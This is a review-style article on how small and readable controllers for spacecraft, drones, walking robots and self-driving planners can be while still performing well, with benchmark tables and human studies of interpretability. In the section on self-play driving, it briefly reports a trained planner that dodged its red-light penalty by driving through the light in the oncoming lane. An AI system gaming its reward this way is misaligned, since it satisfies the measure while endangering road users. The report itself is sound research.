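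On a transfer lasting four and a half years, the network that imitated optimal trajectories arrived 5 days later than the optimum, a loss of 0.3%. The one trained by reinforcement learning arrived 15 days late. Comparing a small network with the optimum is more informative than comparing it with a larger network, because no controller of any size can do meaningfully better than the optimum. The gap is therefore a rough upper limit on the capability lost by keeping the network small. For that starting point, limiting the controller to 2,435 parameters added at most about 0.3% to the travel time.

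The networks did less well on some of the other transfers. The network trained by imitation reached Mars at 1,502 metres per second relative to the planet, above the limit of 1,000. The one trained by reinforcement learning met the limit but used about 23 kilograms more fuel than the optimal 366 kilograms. In the landing on comet 67P, however, reinforcement learning found a shorter route that used less fuel than the "optimal" solution the researchers had calculated, which was the best only among similar routes.

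Robustness depended much more on the training method. Holt and colleagues ran 200 simulations with each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target at an acceptable speed, first for imitation and then for reinforcement learning:

| Transfer | Starting errors | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular orbit | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
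| Earth to Mars | 4 / 100 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Asteroid Psyche | 22 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Comet 67P | 100 / 100 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

The two networks in each row are the same size, so 2,500 parameters were enough for the robust behaviour. Someone who tested only the imitating network on the Mars transfer might have concluded that a network of this size was too small.

The third controller takes its structure from the spinal cord of mammals rather than from a worm. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that makes a simulated rat stand, walk, trot and bound. It controls 31 joints with about 2,200 parameters. The standard networks in the comparison have 100,127 or 108,094, depending on the type of actuator.

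The actuator also affected which controller did better. With pairs of opposing, muscle-like springs at each joint, the rat circuit earned the highest reward, and the best standard network reached a similar level more slowly. When the controllers instead set a target angle for each joint, the best standard network finished slightly ahead. The researchers trained the rat circuit with Mania and colleagues' random search. A standard network trained the same way did worse with both actuators, so the training algorithm doesn't explain the circuit's success. On bumpy ground, which was absent from all the controllers' training, the rat circuit did at least as well as the standard networks.

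Bhattasali and colleagues trained each standard network only once per actuator, so the small differences in reward could be luck. Luck would need to have a much larger effect to undo the main finding, that a controller with about a fiftieth of the parameters performed at a similar level. However, the researchers built neuroscientists' knowledge of how the spinal cord coordinates the legs into the small controller's wiring, and set the 33 parameters of its rhythm-generating part by hand. Decades of research on animals thus replaced some of the parameters that a standard network has to learn.

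Because the wiring is known, the researchers could also test what individual parts do. When they switched off two types of neuron that keep the left and right legs alternating, the simulated rat bounded instead of trotting, as mice without these neurons do. Switching off another group left the trot unchanged.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests. Each test compares one measurement with a threshold, such as "is the pole leaning right by more than 0.02 radians?", and the answer determines which test comes next. Each path ends in a leaf, which names an action. Trees are attractive because following one requires no arithmetic, but they are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a neural network first and extracted a tree from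 it. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Train a large network to do the task well. For each state s and action a, it should also give Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking that action.
2. Let the network control the machine and record the states it passes through.
3. Label each state with the action that the network would choose, and add it to a growing dataset.
4. Draw a training sample from the dataset, choosing states in proportion to how much a mistake there could cost.
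5. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
6. Let the new tree control the machine, record the states it reaches, and return to step 3.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 6 deals with the compounding errors of imitation learning, because each new tree learns what the network would do in the states that the previous tree's mistakes led to.

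VIPER adds step 4 to an older method called DAGGER. The weight of a state is the expected reward of the network's own choice minus that of the worst action. Suppose the pole is nearly upright, and pushing left is worth 100 points and pushing right 99. The weight is 1, because either push will do. If the pole is about to fall and the values are 90 and 5, the weight is 85. The tree's limited number of tests then goes to the states where the choice of action matters most. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several controllers that act at the same time.

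VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes (tests and leaves together) that earned perfect scores on cart-pole and on the video game *Pong*. The *Pong* tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of pixels, so here too the node count excludes the processing needed to extract those positions from the image.

Bastani and colleagues start from the view that large networks do better than simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. The drone controller fits this view. All 1,000 of Eschmann and colleagues' large networks trained successfully, which the researchers put down partly to their size, and a much smaller network could then be trained to copy them. If this holds generally, much of the apparent performance loss from using a small controller comes from the difficulty of training it directly. Engineers can reduce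 that loss by training a large network first and a small one to copy it, though they still need the resources to train the large one.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly if no tree of the permitted kind comes close to the network's behaviour. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't offer the best possible performance for their size.

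*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't read a tree with hundreds of nodes, because nobody could work through such a deep tree to explain its actions. This seems too strong for a single decision, since a well-balanced tree with 1,000 nodes has about 500 leaves and reaching any one of them takes about nine comparisons. The objection is much more convincing for the whole policy, because a reader would have to keep track of about 500 separate cases to know what the machine might do.

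### Training a tree directly

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, train the tree directly instead of extracting it. Their method, SYMPOL, starts with a full tree of 127 tests and 128 leaves. Each test has a score and a threshold for every measurement and uses the measurement with the highest score.

Ordinary network training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the result. This fails for a tree because a slight change in a threshold usually has no effect, but occasionally sends the decision down another branch. SYMPOL uses exact yes-or-no tests when the tree acts, but calculates the adjustments as if each test were a smooth transition. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the tree. A full-size network estimates future rewards during training,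 but the finished controller doesn't need it.

Training is still delicate, because changing a test near the top of the tree changes which inputs reach the tests below it. Marton and colleagues made training more stable by basing later updates on more and more experience. After training, they removed tests whose results were already determined by earlier ones, which left 50.5 nodes on average.

They compared these trees with a conventional network and with trees extracted from it by a simplified form of VIPER. They tested both methods on a range of tasks, some of which appear below. Higher scores are better throughout, and each is an average of 25 test runs:

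| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Extracted, up to 8 tests deep | Extracted, up to 5 tests deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 | 446 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −72 | −80 | −75 | −97 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Swing up and hold a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,251 |
| Land a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 | −197 |
| Cross a grid with lava | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
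| Average number of nodes | – | 50.5 | 291.6 | 60.3 |

On three of the six tasks, every method comes close to the network or the SYMPOL tree matches it. On the lava grid, the SYMPOL tree beats the network. On the pendulum and especially the landing task, all the trees do much worse than the network. Small trees made with the full VIPER method perform about as well as the extracted trees, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports, so the simplified extraction doesn't explain the extracted trees' weak results.

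Marton and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of test a tree uses. For a cart at rest in the centre, the cart-pole rule above switches from pushing left to pushing right where 30θ + 8ω crosses zero. On a graph of θ against ω, this boundary is a sloping line. A tree tests one measurement at a time, so it can draw only horizontal and vertical lines and has to approximate the slope with a staircase. Finer control needs more steps, and therefore more nodes. In a grid world, by contrast, the useful tests are yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is lava in the next square, and a tree suits them well.

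SYMPOL's trees are slightly smaller than the shallower extracted trees, yet they score 140 points higher on landing and over 900 points higher on the pendulum. Much of the extracted trees' loss on these tasks therefore came from how they were made. SYMPOL's tree still scores almost 300 points below the network on landing, and the experiment doesn't show whether a better tree of that size exists.

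Reading a tree can be useful when it is small. SYMPOL's tree for the hill-climbing car essentially pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, with a strength that depends mainly on its position. In another grid task, the researchers read the tree and saw that it followed the wall and avoided lava but had not learned to look for the goal. This was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the controller got stuck, as they had expected. Retraining on varied layouts produced a tree that solved them. The conventional controllers had the same fault, but someone would have had to think of the right test to find it.

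### What makes a task cheap to control

The small controllers that did well had a good deal in common:

| Controller | Parameters | Inputs | Left outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear policy, running robot | 102 | 17 readings | Exact measurements from the simulator |
| Atari player | Grows in training | One per picture fragment | Image encoder and dictionary |
| Quadrotor (Eschmann and colleagues) | 2,084 | 22 numbers | State estimator, choice of path |
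| Spacecraft (Holt and colleagues) | 2,435 or 2,500 | 6 or 7 numbers | Navigation, final approach |
| Rat (Bhattasali and colleagues) | About 2,200 | 101 readings and a target speed | Exact measurements from the simulator |

Most of these controllers receive a short list of meaningful numbers. A linear policy needs one weight for each input-action pair, so the number of inputs limits how small it can be. Each image that enters the 2020 steering system contains 46,800 numbers. An earlier step must reduce the image to a short list before a tiny controller can use it, and how hard that is depends on the scene, not the controller.

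Smooth dynamics also help, because a simple formula can cover a wide range of situations if a small change in the state calls for a small change in the action. When the laws of motion are exactly linear and the penalty for errors grows with their square, the best possible controller is provably linear, so C(k) is exactly zero once the size limit allows one weight for each pairing of a state variable with an action. Mania and colleagues' random search came close to this optimum on a difficult problem of this kind without being given the laws of motion.

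Smoothness isn't strictly necessary. A walking robot's feet hit the ground abruptly, and both the linear policies and the rat circuit handled that, at least in simulation. Trees do well in grid worlds, where nothing is smooth. Success seems to depend on whether the right action follows a simple pattern that the chosen kind of controller can express. A linear rule can express a sloping boundary more simply than a tree can, but a tree is simpler for a list of exceptions.

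A controller also needs memory when its inputs leave out something important, and extra parameters are no substitute. The spacecraft networks and linear policies have no memory because their inputs already contain everything they need. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a memoryless network with more than 65,000 parameters to drive a model car. It lapped faster than an expert human driver. But when they trained it on simulated cars with widely varying grip, weight and balance, it drove more slowly, because it couldn't identify which car it was driving and had to choose actions that were safe for all of them. The drone controller has a thirtieth of the parameters but can adapt to each drone because it has a memory. The tasks are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, though Eschmann and colleagues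 make the same argument about drones.

Sixteen numbers are enough memory for the drone's controller because it only has to capture the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio and the response of its motors, which hardly change during a flight. A controller that had to track many things moving independently would need much more memory.

These controllers are also given their goals. The spacecraft has a fixed destination, the rat a set speed and the quadrotor a target position. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that navigates using camera images and language, and flies with Eschmann and colleagues' controller without retraining it. Other software plans the path and sends it to the controller as a moving target, so the 2,084-parameter controller only has to keep the drone on the path.

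## Driving in traffic: how much network size matters

Networks with 19 neurons can keep a car in its lane on familiar roads, where the right steering angle depends only on the shape of the road and the car's position on it. In traffic, the car must also respond to other road users, whose number keeps changing and who react to what it does. It must obey signals and priority rules, so the right action can change even when nothing on the road has moved. It must also follow a route, which may mean changing lanes well before a turn. And it will sometimes encounter events, such as a crashed car or a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block, that hardly appear in recordings of ordinary driving.

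Driving in traffic takes more inputs. The 2,084-parameter drone controller needed 22 numbers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gave its traffic planner up to 20 nearby road users and 160 points on the map, with several numbers for each. A planner is a controller that also decides when to yield, overtake or change lanes. To supply these inputs, other software must first turn the sensor data into a list of objects.

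Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a simulated benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. Its standard test set, Val14, covers 14 common types of driving situation. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions the planner caused, near misses, progress, comfort and whether the car obeys some traffic rules. In the non-reactive version of the test, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, a car-following formula controls them, so they brake if the tested car pulls out in front of them.

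### One network, two ways of training it

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a planner's performance comes from its training and how much from its size. Their network, also called DriveMLP, is a plain feedforward network with 2.33 million parameters. It takes lists rather than camera images as input. The lists describe lanes and traffic lights, the route, nearby road users with their speeds and headings, stationary objects, and the car's own motion. A small sub-network processes each item on a list separately. The network then averages the results, so the summary has the same length however many cars are nearby. The output is a steering angle and an acceleration.

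The researchers first trained this network by ordinary imitation learning. They then trained a fresh copy in closed loop. The network drove a simulated car through recorded scenes, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for staying close to where the human driver had been at the same moment:

reward = 0.7 × exp(−d / 3m) + 0.3 × exp(−w / 4).

d is the distance between the car and the human's position, m is how far the human moved in the last time step, and w is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. The reward for a perfect match is 1. If the human moved 1 metre in the last step, the reward for a car that is 2 metres away and 1 metre per second too slow is 0.59. The run ends with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's speed. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements during training, because the human's path is a sensible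 target only if they behave as they did when the human drove it.

Both methods learn from nuPlan's recordings of human drivers, but only in closed loop does the network learn to recover from its own mistakes. Canevaro and colleagues also tried two other closed-loop methods with the same network:

| Training method | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 53.64 | 32.36 |
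| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Copying mixed with reinforcement learning | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Closed loop with the distance reward | 90.38 | 86.51 |

The best previous imitation planner, Flow Planner, has 14.27 million parameters and scored 83.31 in reactive traffic. A network with a sixth as many parameters scored 3.2 points higher. In non-reactive traffic, the two were level on Val14, and Flow Planner was ahead on another test set, 89.88 to 86.38. The smaller network therefore had an advantage only in reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that imitation teaches a network to rely on coincidences between where other cars are and what the human driver did, and that these no longer hold when the other cars react.

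The jump from 32 to 87 makes copying look worse than it is. PlanTF, an imitation planner with 2.02 million parameters, scored 76.95, so a well-designed network of about the same size can achieve most of that gain by copying. Closed-loop training scored about 10 points higher than PlanTF, and it took 4.7 times as much computation as plain copying.

The same training method improved three existing planners when applied to their main parts. Diffusion Planner rose from 82.80 to 86.05, almost the same as DriveMLP, with only 2.3 million parameters instead of the original 6.04 million. PLUTO rose from 78.11 to 83.41. PlanTF gained only 1.3 points, so the choice of architecture still makes some difference.

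### How far the network can shrink

In an appendix, Canevaro and colleagues varied the size of DriveMLP from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters. They report the closed-loop scores and the improvement over copying, from which the copying scores follow:

| Parameters | Closed-loop training | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 82.22 | 28.91 |
| 247,000 | 84.39 | 29.85 |
| 590,000 | 84.96 | 31.76 |
| 1.1 million | 85.74 | 32.04 |
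| 2.3 million | 86.51 | 32.36 |
| 4.6 million | 86.18 | 32.33 |
| 8.7 million | 86.33 | 32.11 |

Shrinking the network from 2.3 million parameters to 112,000 lowered performance by 4.3 points. This is the most direct measurement of how network size affects driving in traffic, because the type of network, the inputs and the training method stayed the same. Networks with more than 2.3 million parameters performed no better.

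Some training settings mattered about as much as size. Raising the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) from 512 to 2,048 lowered the score by 4.0 points. Letting the network choose an action twice a second during training, instead of once, lowered it by 4.2. In each of these tests, the best setting was the one the researchers used for the 2.3-million-parameter network. They probably chose the settings for that size, so the smallest network might lose less than 4.3 points with settings chosen for it, and the largest networks might also score higher with their own.

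A score in the eighties is also a modest standard. Replaying the human's recorded drive without reacting to other cars scores 82.02 in reactive traffic, about the same as the 112,000-parameter network. The 2.3-million-parameter network scored 94.45 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault, so it caused a collision in roughly 5% of scenes, each only seconds long. It sometimes swung into the opposite lane after a turn, braked too late, or missed its chance to cross a junction.

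DriveMLP did much worse in rare situations. InterPlan is a set of nuPlan scenes that researchers altered to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. DriveMLP averaged 37.07 on InterPlan's 80 official scenes, and Flow Planner averaged 36.59. Canevaro and colleagues tested different network sizes only on Val14, so a small network might lose much more in rare situations than the 4.3 points it lost in common ones.

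### Rules written by hand

Canevaro and colleagues left hand-written planners out of their comparison, as well as planners trained with rewards based on traffic rules. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, include both, along with their own planner, TerraZero, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' planner, GIGAFLOW. The table combines their figures with Canevaro and colleagues':

| Planner | Trained parameters | Val14, reactive | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
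|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | None | 77.33 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | None | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates (hand-written) | None | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| Flow Planner | 14.27 million | 83.31 | 36.59 |
| DriveMLP | 2.33 million | 86.51 | 37.07 |
| GIGAFLOW | 3 million | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | 3.5 million | 94.19 | 70.87 |

The first row is a controller that anyone can read. It follows the centre of the lane and sets its acceleration by the Intelligent Driver Model:

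acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g\* / g)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration allowed, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would drive on an empty road, g the gap to the vehicle ahead and g\* the gap it should keep. If a is 1 metre per second squared, v is 10 metres per second, v₀ is 15 metres per second and g\* is 20 metres, the car speeds up at 0.55 metres per second squared when the gap is 40 metres and slows at 0.98 when it is 15. This one-line formula scores slightly higher than PlanTF, which has two million parameters. But the benchmark uses the same formula to drive the other cars, which may inflate its score.

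PDM-Closed builds on this formula. At each step it simulates several paths with different distances from the lane's centre and different car-following settings. It scores each path for progress, time to collision, comfort and lane-keeping, then follows the best one. It has no trained parameters, yet it beats DriveMLP by 5.6 points on Val14. Part of that lead comes from optimizing much of what the benchmark measures, because its scoring rule overlaps heavily with the benchmark's own.

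Hand-written rules do worse in situations their programmers didn't plan for. PDM-Closed's score falls to 42 on InterPlan. Its extended version, SPDM, scores 63.66 there when it considers 60 candidate paths per step, but only 42.00 with 15, the setting that works best in ordinary traffic.

### Modest networks with enormous practice

The two planners at the top of the Val14 column learned by self-play, in which one network controls many or all of the vehicles in a simulation and learns from all of their experience. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. Their network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, or 9,500 years of continuous driving. The training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and used no human driving data. The policy network has 3 million parameters, and a second network of the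 same size estimated future rewards during training.

The researchers varied the vehicles' behavior by giving each one different weights for the parts of its reward, such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. Some vehicles drove cautiously, while others ran lights or even drove against traffic, and the network had to handle all of them.

Their results during training show how easily someone could mistake an undertrained network for one that is too small. In one test, an obstacle forced several motorway lanes to merge into one, and the network stayed the same size throughout training. After 100 million steps of experience, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes managed to merge from the far lane, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably.

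More training experience also went with higher scores when comparing different planners. DriveMLP trained for 100 million steps and scored 86.51. *CaRL* (2025) lists up to a billion samples for its nuPlan planner, which scored 90.60. GIGAFLOW trained for more than a trillion steps and scored 93.8. These planners also differ in their rewards and inputs, so experience may not explain the whole difference in scores.

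Fast simulators have made this much practice feasible. On a single server processor, Wu and colleagues measured 745,000 vehicle steps per second for PufferDrive and 1.3 million for TerraZero, compared with 22,000 for GPUDrive, an earlier system. TerraZero also adds construction cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers to its training scenes. Its 3.5-million-parameter network scored 70.87 on InterPlan, while the best planner with a language model scored 53 with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues credit the training scenes rather than the network's size. That is plausible, but it also means that the planner had trained on events fairly similar to InterPlan's "rare" ones.

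Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's approach with networks of 596,000 and 638,000 parameters. On three benchmarks in the CARLA driving simulator, their driving scores were between 17 and 30, far below GIGAFLOW's 92 to 99. Most of this gap probably has causes other than network size. The researchers had tried larger networks in preliminary experiments and found little difference, and their networks had practised for only 630 and 57 simulated years.

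Many of the lost points came from differences between the training rules and CARLA's. Sisask and colleagues never penalised their networks for failing to stop at stop signs, and CARLA does. They inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that 84% occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which their own simulator allowed. In most of the others, the network had learned to avoid the penalty by passing the light in the oncoming lane. The 638,000-parameter network collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. A fifth of GIGAFLOW's parameters may therefore be enough for avoiding collisions, though this wasn't a controlled test.

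Long practice among copies of itself doesn't guarantee that a planner will drive well among other kinds of cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes planners that almost never caused a collision among their own copies but did much worse among cars that used the car-following formula, even after 100 billion steps. Varying the vehicles' rewards, as GIGAFLOW does, reduces this problem. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference between self-play driving and human driving as one of the main obstacles to using such planners on real roads. It is also unclear whether self-play itself is what matters, because in *DriveZero* (2026), planners that practised among copies of themselves did about as well as one that practised only among recorded and rule-based traffic.

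### Evidence that size does help

The strongest evidence for larger networks comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network predicted the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. They then adapted the networks to follow a route and tested them in closed loop, counting a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. The number of failures fell steadily as training computation increased.

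The researchers increased network size and data together. For every tenfold increase in computation, the best network was about 4.3 times larger and the best number of training examples about 2.8 times larger. Their closed-loop result therefore doesn't show what size contributes by itself. The formula behind their analysis does separate the two:

prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears, but for a network limited to k parameters, the term A / k^α remains. This term is the capability cost C(k), measured in prediction error instead of driving performance. The formula implies that any limit on size adds some prediction error.

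This seems to conflict with DriveMLP, which stopped improving at 2.3 million parameters. The amount of data may explain the difference. DriveMLP trained on about 270,000 scenes of 15 seconds, or roughly 1,100 hours of driving, and Waymo's networks had about 400 times as much. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that larger driving models did significantly better when they had enough training data. Baniodeh and colleagues mention another study in which the largest models overfitted. Waymo's networks also had to predict what other people would do, which may take more parameters than choosing one car's next action.

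Still, for the same amount of training computation, the best driving network had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Smaller networks could make up some of the difference from larger ones by generating more possible futures and combining them, but beyond a certain point, it took less computation to improve results by using a larger network.

Baniodeh and colleagues also found that prediction error and closed-loop failures fell together, which qualifies the earlier warnings about open-loop tests. They point out that studies that found a mismatch usually compared networks with different designs and training objectives, while they kept the design fixed. Open-loop error may therefore be a reasonable guide to the effect of size within one family of networks, even though it ranks different kinds of planner badly.

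### Driving from camera images

Planners that work directly from camera images perform much worse in simulation than those that receive exact lists of objects. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used front and back cameras and successfully completed 48.2% of a benchmark's 220 short routes, compared with 30.7% for the best earlier camera-based system in the comparison. Two images at the resolution it used contain more than two million numbers, while a typical object list contains a few thousand at most. In the original laboratories' tests, larger image-processing networks also usually crashed less often in unfamiliar conditions.

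The training method in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) suggests that the extra size is for handling camera images. Training a large camera-based network by self-play would have taken too much computation, because every step of practice requires running the whole network. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues therefore first trained a compact network that received object lists. They then trained the large network to copy it, using simple images in which cars are plain boxes. Finally, they retrained only the image-processing part on realistic pictures and left the planning part unchanged.

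The large network, taught by a small one, scored 38.5 out of 100 in a photorealistic simulator, slightly ahead of the best imitation-trained rival at 38.1. This reverses the approach in the previous section, where large networks taught small ones. The reversal makes sense if the large network needs most of its size for perception rather than for making decisions.

That would favour a large perception system with a small planner behind it. But an object list may record a cyclist's position and speed while omitting the glance over the shoulder that comes before a turn. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their limited set of object features is one reason their networks' improvement began to level off. A richer description of the scene might help the planner drive better, but it would give a human inspector more to understand.

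### Waymo's networks and arguments from crash records

Baniodeh and colleagues' 84 networks are research models, so the planner in Waymo's taxis may be a different size. The researchers say the best sizes were small enough for such improvements to carry over to onboard systems, which have to respond quickly. Even the smallest of the 84 has 900,000 parameters, far more than a person could trace.

A company can argue that a planner is safe by counting crashes, even if no one can read the planner. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. If crashes happen independently, a car would have to drive about three times that far, or 2.5 million kilometres, without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Every significant change to the planner weakens the argument, because a different system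 drove the earlier kilometres.

GIGAFLOW's planner averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in its developers' own simulator, where it drove among copies of itself that were all set to drive safely. Those simulated kilometres can't replace real ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can make no claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a planner to a real vehicle.

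### The distance to a readable controller

The size a traffic planner needs depends on how well it must drive. The 112,000-parameter version of DriveMLP handles common situations moderately well, with about 105 times as many parameters as the 19-neuron steering controller, which has 1,065. GIGAFLOW drives to a much higher standard, with a policy about 2,800 times the size of the steering controller. It was involved in 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and its developers traced all of them to faulty starting positions, sensor errors or other road users. These parameter counts all exclude perception.

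At one parameter per second, a person could read all the parameters of the steering controller in 18 minutes, those of the smallest DriveMLP in 31 hours and those of GIGAFLOW in five weeks, but would not necessarily understand how any of the three works. Researchers can still test a large planner, for example by removing one car from the scene to see whether the chosen action changes, but this does not let them follow the planner's calculations.

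The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Canevaro and colleagues tested nothing below 112,000 parameters, but the networks' scores fell faster towards the small end. Shrinking a network from 247,000 parameters to 112,000 lowered the score by 2.2 points, more than shrinking it from 2.3 million to 590,000. A network of a thousand parameters might therefore do very badly.

The hand-written planners are a better guide to how much worse readable controllers drive in traffic today. The best of them trails the best network by about 2 points on ordinary scenes and by 7 on rare ones, though no single setting of SPDM achieves both results. Programmers can explain every line of such a planner, but nobody could work through its decisions by hand, because each one involves simulating and scoring dozens of possible paths.

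## Whether people can inspect small controllers

Apart from formal proof, the main benefit claimed for small controllers is that people can inspect them, which should let people predict what the machine will do and find its faults before they cause harm. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) described ways to test such claims on people. In one of them, forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and have to work out the model's output. An inspector also has to notice when an output is wrong and judge whether the system might fail in situations nobody has tried, and people who are good at forward simulation may still be bad at both.

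### Working out the next action

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) includes a forward-simulation test with driving controllers, which are decision trees with a short formula at each leaf. In a similar tree for landing a spacecraft, one path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the angular velocity is above zero. That path sets the main engine's command to 2.1 × the craft's angle + 0.2.

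In the test, 34 people calculated driving commands by hand from a tree, a written version of a tree, and a neural network. For each, they were given three sets of inputs and calculated two commands per set. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network, and both the tree and the written version were much faster to work through than the network. Practice didn't help, since scores were highest on the first attempt. Seeing a picture of the traffic didn't help either.

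Small trees are therefore simulatable in Lipton's sense, and more so than a neural network. But the participants only had to do arithmetic. As with the cart-pole rule, someone can calculate a controller's next command without being able to predict where the machine will end up.

Trees of this kind can also drive reasonably well. On a simulated stretch of motorway in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters earned a reward of 911, compared with 901 for a network with 862 parameters and 897 for one with 71,426. The tree made no unsafe lane changes in ten trips, but another four-leaf tree, whose formulas each used one measurement instead of two, made 30. The effect of simpler formulas is clearer in the spacecraft task, where trees whose formulas could use every measurement scored 300, those limited to two measurements scored 258, and those limited to one scored 190, just below the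 200 that counts as a successful landing.

More recent studies have used similar tests. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people the same task. Both studies recorded response times, and *ReShap* also recorded accuracy and trust, though each person rated their trust after only four trials. In both studies the tree was a readable substitute for a trained network and played better than the network, so an engineer could use the tree instead. Predicting a few single actions is a much narrower task than auditing a controller, which would mean looking for situations where its actions are bad.

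In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) write that trees extracted from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. Their method tries a simplification, reruns the controller, and keeps the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become meaningfully worse. They guide this process with numerical measures of readability rather than human readers.

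Such substitutes are popular because experiments on people are slow and expensive, as *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* points out. Another substitute is to use a language model in place of the reader. These models "can bypass explanations", according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). A correct prediction made without using the explanation is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

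### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity cause people trouble. They wrote sets of rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, an alien might want spices in certain weather and moods. About 370 people passed the practice questions and completed the experiments. They predicted the rules' output, checked a proposed output, or decided whether changing one input would make a difference.

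Newly defined concepts slowed people down most, adding about 6 seconds each to the response time, while each extra line of rules added about 1 second. Repeating the same terms in several lines had no reliable effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own definition than when the rules spelled it out wherever it was needed, which made the lines longer but fewer.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This may be because the rule sets had at most ten lines, apart from separately defined concepts, and because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. People did get more "what if" questions wrong than questions that asked them to predict an output, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. An auditor most needs to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the car would still brake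 if the pedestrian were a metre further left.

A hidden neuron resembles a separately defined concept, because a reader has to calculate its value before using it in the next step. The 19-neuron steering network has 18 hidden neurons, while the experiment tested at most five concepts. The neurons also carry their values over from one frame to the next, whereas the aliens' rules carried nothing over. However, people's preference for a few long lines gives weak, indirect support to Lemmel and Grosu's view that a few complicated neurons are easier to follow than many simple ones. The support is weak because reading a sentence about the weather is very different from solving a differential equation.

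### Noticing a mistake

A readable model can make people worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

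In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow its predictions for ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

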